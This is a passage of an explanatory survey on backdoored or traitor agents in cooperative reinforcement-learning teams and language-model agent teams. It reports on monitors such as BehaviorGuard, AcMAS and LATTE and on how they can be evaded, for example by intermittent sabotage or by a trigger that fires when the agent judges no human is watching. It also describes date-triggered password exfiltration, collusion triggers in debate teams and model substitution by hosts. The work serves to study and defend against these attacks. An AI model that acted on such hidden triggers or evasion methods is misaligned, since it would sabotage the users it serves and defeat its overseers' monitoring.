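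The formula does not use what the agent observes. Suppose a clean agent goes left with probability 0.99 when its landmark is on the left and 0.01 when it is on the right, and each case occurs half the time. The mean is then 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.49, and every clean step scores 1. Every step of a traitor that always goes the wrong way also scores 1. A traitor could therefore avoid detection by taking ordinary actions at the wrong moments.

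### Replacing suspect actions

*BehaviorGuard* can also override the policy during a run. It marks a step as suspect if the drift score is above the 95th percentile of clean steps. After five suspect steps in a row, it replaces each of the policy's actions with probability one half until a step looks normal again. The replacement, called the *reference action*, is the most common action at that step number in clean runs.

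If a traitor sabotaged the team for 20 steps, as BLAST's does on 8m, the program could first intervene at the fifth step and would replace about eight of the 20 actions. The reference actions are also crude, because they depend on the time step and not on the situation. In StarCraft, the usual action at step 12 might be to shoot an enemy who is already dead.

In a cooperative team, the program counts suspect steps for each agent and combines the counts. When the combined count is high enough, it may replace any member's action, including a clean member's, so it doesn't have to identify the traitor. The paper doesn't specify how the program combines the counts, which matters when there is only one traitor. No agent's count can exceed five, so if the program averaged the counts, it would act only when every member's count had reached five, and a lone traitor could never trigger it. If it used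 the highest count, one traitor could trigger it, but so could a false alarm about any one member.

### How well it works

The main cooperative test used MARNet, the attack that plants a backdoor in every agent. The table shows win rates for teams trained with QMIX and COMA, another algorithm for training teams.

| Defence | QMIX, no trigger | QMIX, trigger | COMA, no trigger | COMA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
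| None | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 35.7% |
| Further training | 98.6% | 82.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| BIRD | 93.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 98.7% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| *BehaviorGuard* | 98.5% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

*BehaviorGuard* restored nearly all the lost wins, but BIRD came within two percentage points of it on both teams, and SHINE did better than it with QMIX. *BehaviorGuard*'s clearest advantage is that it leaves the policy unchanged, whereas BIRD and SHINE retrain it. In single-agent games, recording 1,000 clean episodes took 19 minutes, and the monitor then increased the total time to run 1,000 episodes from 13.8 to 16.2 minutes. SHINE needed almost seven hours in all.

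A separate test used an attack modelled on BLAST, in which the trigger is a sequence of moves. Its measure is the share of lost performance that a defence recovers:

(result with the defence − result without it) / (clean result − result without it)

*BehaviorGuard* recovered 0.953, SHINE 0.840 and BIRD 0.817. The paper doesn't give the winning rates behind these figures or the number of agents that carried the backdoor. Three of its researchers also worked on BLAST, so their imitation of BLAST is probably faithful, but an independent test would be more convincing. BIRD's result is surprisingly good, since it flagged only two of nine BLAST teams in Fang and colleagues' earlier test. Perhaps the newer test applied BIRD's repair to every policy, flagged or not.

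Results for the same defence can differ widely between papers. Provable Defense, which filters observations during play, lowered a Breakout agent's normal score only slightly in the Plan2Cleanse tests. In the *BehaviorGuard* tests, it more than halved the normal score, from 445.3 to 212.2.

The need for clean runs is a serious limitation. The paper assumes a user who has only the finished policy from a contractor or a download and can't afford to train another, so the user has no clean policy to record. The paper suggests using a limited number of offline runs or old logs, but a first-time buyer has no old logs. The buyer could record test episodes of the delivered policy, in which the trigger would almost certainly not appear. Comparing later behavior with these recordings might reveal a sudden change when the trigger does appear, but anything odd about the policy beforehand would count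 as normal. A change of opponents or a legitimate update would also require new recordings.

The researchers leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. The rule of five suspect steps in a row seems easy to evade. A traitor could sabotage the team for four steps, act normally on the fifth, and repeat. It would spend 16 of 20 steps on sabotage without the program replacing any action, although the score for the whole run might still reveal it afterwards. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes a similar weakness in an older detector, which checks whether each action is likely given the previous one. An attacker who knows about that detector can interfere less often, or in only a few states.

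### Does every backdoor leave a trace?

*BehaviorGuard* claims that backdoored policies inevitably drift even without a trigger. If that were true, "identical behavior" in the strict sense of equal action probabilities would be impossible.

If an attacker keeps the clean network and adds a small program that takes over when the trigger appears, the drift score does not change at all before the trigger. Training a backdoor into a network often leaves a trace, but an attacker can sometimes avoid leaving one.

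A trace isn't proof of a backdoor either. Two honest training runs can produce policies with different habits, so an honest agent may also drift from the recorded average. The unusually regular backdoored policies in the sumo contest had drift scores that were less spread out but no higher. This may be why the basic score caught only 45 to 52% of triggered episodes in two-player contests, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of clean ones. Adding a measure of how abruptly the drift changes from step to step raised the detection rate to between 88 and 92%.

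### Teammates that watch one another

A monitor like *BehaviorGuard* must be able to read an agent's action probabilities and override its actions. In a jointly run team, a participant may allow neither, and the others can then only watch what her agent does.

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) has the agents monitor one another. While the team learns to cooperate, a recurrent network learns to predict how likely a teammate is to take each action, using only the watching agent's own observations. After deployment, the agent compares these predictions with what the teammate does and computes a "normality score". If an agent expects its teammate to go right with probability 0.9 at each of five steps, a clean teammate would go left all five times only about once in 100,000 tries.

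Because the prediction depends on the situation, this method could catch an ordinary action taken at the wrong moment, which the drift score can miss. Kazari and colleagues report that the method detects the leading attacks in simulation and limits the harm from attacks it can't detect. Their later paper, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adapts the method to continuous actions by having the network predict a bell-shaped distribution over possible actions instead of a probability for each. Detectors for teams of language-model agents, such as the one in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), also compare each agent with a baseline of normal behavior.

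Teammates have only a partial view, so an honest agent may surprise them by acting on something they haven't seen. Clean teammates also behave unusually after BLAST's trigger, moving more and shooting less, so a monitor might flag them along with the traitor. It might flag them instead if they see more of one another than of the traitor.

Researchers faced the problem of false alarms long before they studied backdoors. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011), an agent guesses each teammate's plan from its actions. If several guesses fit, it picks the one in which the team members disagree most. The paper proves that, in simple teams, this method catches every teamwork failure if the agent considers every possible plan. But in an example with two attackers and a scout, the agent raised an alarm in all eight cases, including two in which nothing was wrong.

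A user can also block dangerous actions without identifying the traitor. A *shield* is a program that stops an agent from taking an unsafe action. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for splitting a team's shield into separate shields that work without communication. In the landmark team, shields could prevent collisions, but they wouldn't stop a disc from abandoning its landmark, because leaving is safe. The shield also has to run somewhere the attacker can't switch it off, which rules out the attacker's own hardware.

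### Training a team to expect a traitor

Computer scientists call a fault *Byzantine* if the faulty member keeps running but may do anything, including deliberately mislead the others. A hidden traitor and a robot with a broken sensor both fit this description. Computer networks often cope with such faults by filtering out bad messages. Sun and Wang (2026) point out in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* that filtering isn't enough for a team of agents, because a harmful action has already changed the world by the time anyone could filter it.

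One response is to prepare the agents during training. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggested treating every agent as a potential adversary while the team learns. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, object that this can make agents too cautious, since an attacker is unlikely to control all their teammates. Their own method has each agent estimate whom it can trust:

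1. At the start of a training episode, the program may make one agent an adversary. The adversary learns to lower the team's reward as much as it can.
2. Each clean agent has a small network that estimates, from what the agent has observed so far, which teammate is the adversary. The simulator knows the right answer, so it can correct the estimate during training.
3. The agent's policy uses the estimate as an input. The agent can then cooperate with teammates it trusts and protect itself from one it suspects.

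Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the best policy of this kind does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as the best policy that never updates its suspicions. The proof assumes that the estimates follow Bayes' rule exactly, which a trained network only approximates.

On a simple matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle, the method's average reward across several kinds of disruption was 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% higher than that of the methods it was compared with. When no agent was an adversary, it did about as well as MAPPO. In one StarCraft game with agents trained by older methods, the adversary walked downwards and two clean marines followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone. With the new method, the marines kept concentrating their fire, and the wounded ones pulled back.

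The StarCraft battle pits four marines against three, so if one of the four defects, the three clean marines still match the enemy in number. In BLAST's 3m battle, a defection leaves two clean marines against three enemies, and even the best judgment may not be enough to win.

A trigger also makes it harder to judge whether to trust a teammate. Li and colleagues assume that each agent is either cooperative or an adversary for the whole episode. Suppose the agents trained with adversaries that usually start their sabotage at once, so that an adversary is half as likely as a clean agent to take a normal step. Ten normal steps then reduce the odds that a teammate is an adversary by a factor of about 1,000. If the teammate then starts its sabotage and each bad step doubles the odds, it takes ten bad steps to return to the original odds, which is half of BLAST's 20-step attack period. An adversary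 could learn to cooperate at first, and the agents would then learn to be slower to trust it. But none of the tests used an adversary that waits for a trigger.

Robust training also tends to protect best against the attacks it includes. ROMANCE trains a team against a varied population of attackers, but in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), a new attack on a single agent damaged teams trained this way more than rival attacks did.

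### Why a good record doesn't certify a team

Sun and Wang study whether a team can learn to be secure while running with compromised members. In their model, a central planner assigns an action to every agent. A fixed but unknown group of agents sees the plan and may change its own actions. The planner sees the reward and the next state, but not what the agents did.

The *security value* W(π) is the lowest average return that the compromised agents could force on a policy π. The best security value any policy can achieve is v*. If the planner uses policy πₖ in episode k, its *security regret* is the sum of v* − W(πₖ) over all episodes, which splits into two parts:

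Σ [v* − W(πₖ)] = Σ [v* − mₖ] + Σ [mₖ − W(πₖ)]

Here mₖ is the average return that πₖ earns against what the compromised agents actually do. The last sum, the *response gap*, measures how much more harm they could have done, and the planner can't observe this gap.

A small example shows why. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 once per episode, and the planner knows that agent 2 is compromised. The team earns 1 if agent 2 plays 0. If agent 2 plays 1, the team earns 1 only if agent 1 has chosen a fixed secret number, either 0 or 1. So far, agent 2 has always played 0, so the team has earned 1 in every episode without learning anything about the secret number. Whatever the planner tells agent 1 to play would be wrong for one of the two possible numbers. For at least one of them, the expected security regret over K episodes is therefore at least K/2, however large K is.

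The owner can watch a thousand good games and still not know how badly the team could do once someone triggers the backdoor, because the traitor was dormant in all of them.

Sun and Wang also give a learning method with a guarantee. Its expected security regret is at most the expected response gap plus

114 × H² × S × √(A × K × Λ)

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and Λ a logarithmic term. This amount grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode falls towards zero if the compromised agents always do their worst. That describes an always-on traitor and not a hidden one.

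The guarantee is far from practical. For a team with one step, one state and four joint actions, the formula's limit on regret drops below the largest possible regret only after about 5 million episodes. Larger teams need many more, because each new agent multiplies the number of joint actions. The method also assumes a subroutine that nearly solves a hard optimisation problem in every episode, and the paper doesn't show that this can be done in a reasonable time.

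The negative result is more useful, but it applies only to what the planner learns from watching the team run. An owner with a simulator can make agent 2 play 1 and find out the secret number. Li and colleagues prove that once the team's policies are fixed, finding the most harmful adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The owner can therefore train an adversary for each position in the team and measure the damage it does. This test can still make the team look safer than it is, because training may miss the worst attack.

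Keeping plans secret can also help the team in this model. Suppose the team earns 1 only if agent 1's choice differs from compromised agent 2's. If agent 2 sees the plan, it can always copy agent 1, and the team earns nothing. If agent 2 has to choose without seeing the plan, agent 1 can toss a coin, and the team earns ½ on average.

### The cost of false alarms and of removing a suspect

When triggers are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a trigger appears in one game out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of triggered games and flags 1% of clean ones, roughly the rates *BehaviorGuard* achieved in two-player contests. Over 100,000 games, the monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

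The obvious response to an alarm is to remove the suspect, but the team then loses a useful member if the suspect is honest. Let q be the probability that the suspect is a traitor, and J the team's average return. If nobody takes over the suspect's role, removal helps on average only if

q × [J(idle) − J(traitor)] > (1 − q) × [J(clean) − J(idle)]

where "idle" means that the member does nothing. This simplifies to a rule that q must be larger than the share of the traitor's total harm that comes from losing a useful member. At a q of 8%, removal makes sense only if nearly all the harm is active sabotage. That is unlikely in a team of three marines, which by Lanchester's square law loses more than half its strength with one of them. The user could wait for more alarms about the same agent, but BLAST's traitor needs only 20 steps to do its damage.

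If a spare agent can fill the suspect's role, a false alarm does little harm, so the user can act on weak evidence. The spare has to come from a different supplier, or it may carry the same backdoor. Some roles are hard to duplicate, such as the single medivac on the StarCraft map MMM.

Replacing a few of a suspect's actions is a milder response than removing the suspect. In games without a trigger, the QMIX team won 98.5% with *BehaviorGuard* running, compared with 99.1% before it was added, and the COMA team did no worse. An attacker can also exploit automatic removal. If the traitor can confuse an honest teammate into acting strangely, the team may remove that teammate and keep the traitor.

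In published tests, robust training has only slightly reduced performance when there is no attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested four agents finding their way across a small grid, with and without an attacker disturbing their observations. Ordinary agents succeeded 95.8% of the time without an attack and 2.5% of the time under the worst one. The best robust agents succeeded 95.0% and 77.5% of the time. The test involved false observations rather than a traitor, and preparing for a bad teammate could reduce performance more. Close cooperation often depends on an agent leaving part of the job to others, and an agent trained to expect bad teammates may do that less.

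Robust training also requires control over how the clean agents learn. A participant in a joint team can train only their own agent this way. A user who has outsourced the whole team would have to ask the contractor, who may be the attacker, to do it.

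## Does the threat carry over to teams of language-model agents?

The idea of a hidden traitor applies to teams of language-model agents with few changes. A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model instructions and tools and acts on what the model writes, for example by searching a database or sending a message. In a team, a manager agent may divide a task among specialists, or a group of equals may debate a question for a few rounds and then vote on the answer.

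| | In a game team | In a language-model team |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A network or a set of rules | A model's weights, with its instructions, tools and memory |
| Observation | Sensor readings | The task, teammates' messages and the output of tools |
| Action | A move | A message or a tool call |
| Failure | A lost battle or an uncovered landmark | A wrong answer, a harmful tool call or leaked data |
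| Supplier | A contractor, participant or repository | A company that hosts the model, the author of an adapter (a small set of extra weights), or a marketplace for agents and tools |

One supplier can compromise many team members at once, because teams often run the same model in every role. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that a backdoor in one fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular job) affects every agent built on it.

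### Compromised agents and misled agents

A supplier can compromise an agent before it joins the team by putting a backdoor in its weights or malicious orders in its instructions. An outsider can mislead an honest agent while it works by planting text for it to read, such as a web page with hidden commands. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The two agents may send the same harmful message, but they need different remedies. A misled agent runs a clean policy, so filtering what it reads can protect it. Filtering does little for a backdoored model unless the owner knows what the trigger looks like, and the backdoor remains in the model when it is used elsewhere.

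Many studies group backdoors in a model's weights with attacks on other parts of the agent. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) applies the word "backdoor" to poisoned memories, plans and observations as well as to poisoned models. In *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for language-model teams, the compromised agent has malicious orders in its standing instructions. An agent's seller could put them there, but an owner could find them by reading the instructions, whereas a backdoor in the weights can't be found that way.

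### Persuasion, triggers and "identical" behaviour

BLAST's traitor could harm its teammates only by changing what they observed, but a language-model agent can also argue with them. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had malicious agents push a chosen wrong answer in a debate. In one version the malicious agents worked independently, and in another each read its allies' messages and either backed their arguments or, if those seemed weak, made a new argument.

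Averaged over three sets of questions and three models, teams answered correctly 35.7% of the time against independent attackers and 30.3% against cooperating ones. The paper calls this a relative drop of 5.34%, but that is the difference in percentage points. The relative drop is about 15%. The effect varied by model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, cooperation lowered GPT-5-Nano's score from 53.5% to 39.3% but Qwen-Plus's only from 73.8% to 72.0%. The attackers took control through prompt injection, but a backdoored model could presumably produce the same arguments once triggered. Persuasion also helps a traitor hide, since *TAMAS* treats an agent that talks nonsense as easier to detect than one that persuades.

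Triggers are more varied too. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes earlier work that sorts them by whether they appear in the user's request, in something the agent observes, or in its own reasoning. It also describes SilentCall, an attack triggered by the date. The agent behaves normally until a chosen year, then sends out passwords alongside its ordinary tool calls in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Nobody has to be near the team to activate this kind of trigger, though a tester can look for it by setting the clock forward. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an agent that first works out whether a human is monitoring it. Because that trigger is a conclusion the agent reaches, there is no fixed phrase or pattern for a filter to find.

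Chang's requirement that a traitor "behave identically to clean agents" is hard to apply here. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an honest agent may answer the same question differently each time. Honest hosts also differ from one another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of services that ran the same named model at different numerical precision. Eight answers were enough to tell one pair apart perfectly (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing), and two other pairs scored 0.85 and 0.67. The services differed in provider as well as precision, so the cause is unclear. An owner who rejected every detectable difference would therefore reject some honest suppliers, but comparing only the share of right answers would miss many differences.

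### Backdoors in a model's weights

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises BadAgent, the best-known early attack on a single agent. BadAgent's developers fine-tuned three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to work in an operating system, on web pages and in an online shop. When the trigger appeared, the agents carried out the attacker's action, such as buying a product the attacker had picked, more than 85% of the time. They never did so without the trigger. Further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%. The main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which came to no more than 500 poisoned examples. A user with access to the data would notice this, but a supplier who fine-tunes in private can easily do it.

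BadAgent harms the agent's own user and involves no teammates. Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026), in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, built a backdoor that depends on the team. Poisoned agents slip a small verbal cue into their messages. Each one responds to

k = the number of visible teammates whose latest message contains a cue

and works normally while k is below a threshold T. Once k reaches T, it argues for the attacker's answer. No part of the program counts the cues, because the model learns the threshold during fine-tuning.

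In the main experiments, eight agents based on a 7-billion-parameter model discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. T was 3, so the backdoor stays dormant with three poisoned agents, because each sees at most two poisoned teammates. Adding a fourth activates it. The table shows how often the team gave the right answer. LATTE is a defence from the same paper.

| Questions | Three poisoned | Four poisoned | Four poisoned, with LATTE |
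|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 76% | 0% | 73% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 72% | 0% | 69% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 0% | 82% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 91% | 1% | 90% |
| OBQA (elementary science) | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| StrategyQA (several steps of reasoning) | 70% | 0% | 70% |

The poisoned agents gave the attacker's answer at most 1% of the time below the threshold and 95 to 100% of the time above it. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples worked much less well, because those agents gave the attacker's answer 24 to 73% of the time below the threshold. The trigger also depends on how many teammates use the cue. In a separate test, repeating the cue in one teammate's message had no effect, but spreading the same number of cues across teammates activated the backdoor 91 to 100% of the time.

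The fall to zero overstates the attacker's control, because half the team is poisoned by then. In a follow-up test with four poisoned agents, the attacker's answer won the most votes on 85% of the CSQA questions, 65% of the MMLU questions and only 15% of the GSM8K questions. Most of the GSM8K votes ended in a tie, so the team failed on that benchmark mainly because the four poisoned agents and the four clean agents split the vote, not because clean agents changed their minds.

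Harm also spread little when the agents used tools. On one benchmark, the poisoned agents chose the attacker's tool 75% of the time above the threshold, but their clean teammates still chose the right tool 90% of the time. On another, the poisoned agents chose the attacker's tool only 34% of the time, and the clean agents did no worse than before. BLAST can defeat a team of eight with one traitor, while this attack needs four and leaves many of the other agents unharmed.

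Poisoned agents also include a cue in 99.7% of their messages even while dormant. An owner who compared their wording with the original model's could find this flaw in the disguise, although it doesn't show in their accuracy. Testing the suspect model alone wouldn't activate the backdoor, but filling all eight places in the team with it should. The backdoor therefore can't stay hidden in a team that uses only the poisoned model, and it suits a mixed team whose members change after testing.

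### A backdoor spread across tools

In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) put the backdoor in the agents' tools and left the models unchanged. Each malicious tool does its normal job but also adds a scrambled fragment of a program to its output, which the agent stores in its memory. When the team has finished, the attacker collects the fragments from all the agents' memories and runs the program if none is missing. A check on any one agent would find only a fragment that does nothing by itself.

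The attack succeeded in 95 to 100% of runs with five models on two sets of 100 tasks, and the teams did their ordinary work about as well as before. On a harder set it succeeded in 51 to 77% of runs, because the models often failed to call the right tools. The success rate was close to zero when the user's request was ordinary. The attacker has to write a request that steers an agent holding private data towards a particular tool.

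This attacker therefore supplies tools, writes the team's task, reads every agent's memory and runs a program afterwards. With all that access, the attacker could probably steal much of the data without a backdoor. The agents also aren't traitors in the sense used for game teams, since each follows its normal policy and the team completes its task. The study is more useful as a warning about checks that cover only one agent or one step at a time.

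An independent team had less success with the attack. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it with four fragments and five locally run models. Of the 981 runs in which a fragment appeared, 43.6% ended with the program running, with rates from 14.5% to 72.1% depending on the model. Small models account for some of the shortfall from 95%, but the two largest, with 26 and 35 billion parameters, also fell well below that figure.

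### Defences that read only text

A user of a hosted model sees messages and tool calls but not the numbers inside the model. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) presents a defence designed for this situation. It trains a small language model on over 100,000 pairs of good and bad debate messages to score how credible a message is. Each protected agent runs its own copy. After every round, the agent scores its teammates and ignores the lowest-scoring few from then on.

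In tests with five honest agents and three malicious ones, accuracy recovered to 83 to 94% by the third round, compared with 97 to 98% without an attack. The scoring added about 5% to the running time. The paper's summary reports nearly 100% detection within two rounds, but its results section gives 85.9 to 92.1%, with 8 to 13% of honest agents wrongly flagged. The published procedure also blacklists a fixed number of agents per round, whether or not any of them is malicious. A team with a dormant traitor would therefore lose honest members, and could keep the traitor if the traitor did its normal work well.

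Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, uses a language model to check each sentence for factual errors and add corrections. Agents whose errors exceed a limit lose their vote. STAR raised the share of right answers by about 37 percentage points on average across both kinds of attack, though some of the gain may come from the checker working out the answer for the team. Because STAR depends on the checker recognizing false statements, it would help less with plans or judgments, whose correctness nobody can look up.

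Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a detector on normal and attacked runs cut off at every possible length, so that it would work on runs still in progress. It flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, typically twelve steps before the end, and 1.1% of runs without fragments. It mostly detected the scrambled text, which is long and looks random. When the researchers rewrote the fragments as ordinary words, detection fell to 65%, or 44% if the detector couldn't use text length. Detectors based on suspicious behaviour failed even on the original version, because the agents were behaving normally. The researchers note that a model backdoored during fine-tuning may leave no comparable trace.

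### Defences that look inside the model

*When Agents Go Rogue* takes its baseline from activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The method, AcMAS, averages the final-layer activations from normal runs to get a reference μ. It then measures how far an agent's current activations h point away from μ:

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

An agent with δ above 0.12 counts as compromised. AcMAS doesn't remove it, but shifts its activations towards normal and has it write its answer again:

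new h = h + λ × (μ − h)

Here λ rises from 0 at δ = 0.12 to 1 at δ = 0.35. An honest agent just over the limit gets only a slight push, so a false alarm harms the team much less than removing a useful member would.

AcMAS caught 92 to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of honest ones. The advantage of keeping suspected agents in the team is clearest on HotPotQA, a set of questions that five specialists answer together. The team finished 96% of its tasks with AcMAS, compared with 68% under a rival method that removed suspected agents. A task counted as finished if the team produced any answer, right or wrong, although the researchers also report nearly full accuracy on three datasets. At λ = 1, the agent's final-layer activations become the average, which holds no information about the current question. This could be a problem for a badly compromised agent with a specialised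 job.

The attacks in these tests used injected instructions, manipulated tools or poisoned memories, not a backdoor from the supplier. As with *BehaviorGuard*, an owner without a clean model would have to take the baseline from the backdoored one. A supplier who knew about AcMAS could try to train that model so that its activations barely changed when the trigger appeared. The researchers leave the study of attackers who adapt to future work.

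LATTE provides the only direct evidence here on backdoored weights. It compares how an agent's activations change between rounds with the changes seen in clean discussions. It withholds the agent's message if the change is unusual, and excludes the agent after two unusual changes in a row. Its results in the earlier table are impressive, but the same researchers built both the attack and the defence. Text-based methods did much worse in the same test. Accuracy recovered to between 0 and 30% with a language model judging the messages, and to between 3 and 17% with a filter for odd words. LATTE flagged 80% of poisoned agents on one of the tool benchmarks while they were still dormant, so the fine-tuning had left a detectable trace.

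| Defence | What it reads | Usable with a hosted model | Attacks in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelNet | Messages | Yes | Persuasion, injected instructions and altered messages |
| STAR | Messages | Yes | Agents under prompt injection |
| Fernandez Arias and colleagues' detector | Messages, actions and tool output | Yes, if the user can log every step | Program fragments from malicious tools |
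| AcMAS | Activations | No | Injected instructions, manipulated tools and poisoned memories |
| LATTE | Activations | No | Backdoored weights |

A hosted-model user therefore can't run the one defence in the table that researchers have tested on backdoored weights. They can still monitor tool calls, which is one way to catch SilentCall, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan*. Monitoring tool calls works against harmful actions, such as sending data to a strange address, but not against bad arguments.

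### When the host serves a different model

In the simplest form of substitution, a company sells access to one model but answers with another, usually to save money. This requires no backdoor. The substitute might be a smaller model, one from a different family, or a fine-tuned variant of the named model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) states the auditor's problem as a comparison of two distributions. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. The auditor tests whether Q = P for prompts drawn from a chosen set.

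Such substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular ones. They used *fingerprinting*, which means sending a model chosen questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 combinations of model and service, the closest match was not the advertised model. One service's GPT-5, for example, looked more like the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

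On test services that the researchers set up with known models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These rates come from only three pairs of models. In four of the eleven mismatches, the service appeared to supply a larger or newer model than the customer ordered. Saving money can't explain those cases, but a service might forward requests for an old model to its replacement.

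A fingerprint match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. Google's own service answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the three resellers averaged about 37%, even though fingerprinting identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. A different model can also score about the same as the original on some tests. The model that one reseller seemed to supply in place of GPT-4o-mini scored within two points of it on a hard science test but eleven points lower on competition mathematics, so an owner who ran only the science test would not have noticed a difference.

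A dishonest host can also answer most requests with the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a host that sends each request to the substitute with probability ρ, and treats detection as hard when ρ is small. If ρ is one in 10,000, an auditor who sends 1,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of receiving any answer from the substitute. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that a host can hide differences between the models by changing its instructions to the model or editing the answers, and that many stronger checks need access that hosted services don't give.

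An attacker who wants to sabotage a team could run the clean model for every request without the trigger and switch to a malicious one when the trigger appears, rather than choosing requests at random. On requests without the trigger, Q = P exactly, so no audit that leaves out the trigger can detect her. On a hosted service, unlike in a policy file, the user never sees the program that does the switching, and the host wouldn't need to train a backdoor into the model.

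Audits are therefore good at catching a seller who cuts costs on a large share of requests, but they can't certify that a service has no hidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing an audit once doesn't show what the service will do later. They also point to earlier work on trusted execution environments, protected hardware that can verify which program and model are running, which would expose a host that secretly switches models. Xiao and colleagues observe, though, that this kind of check doesn't establish that the named model behaves safely.
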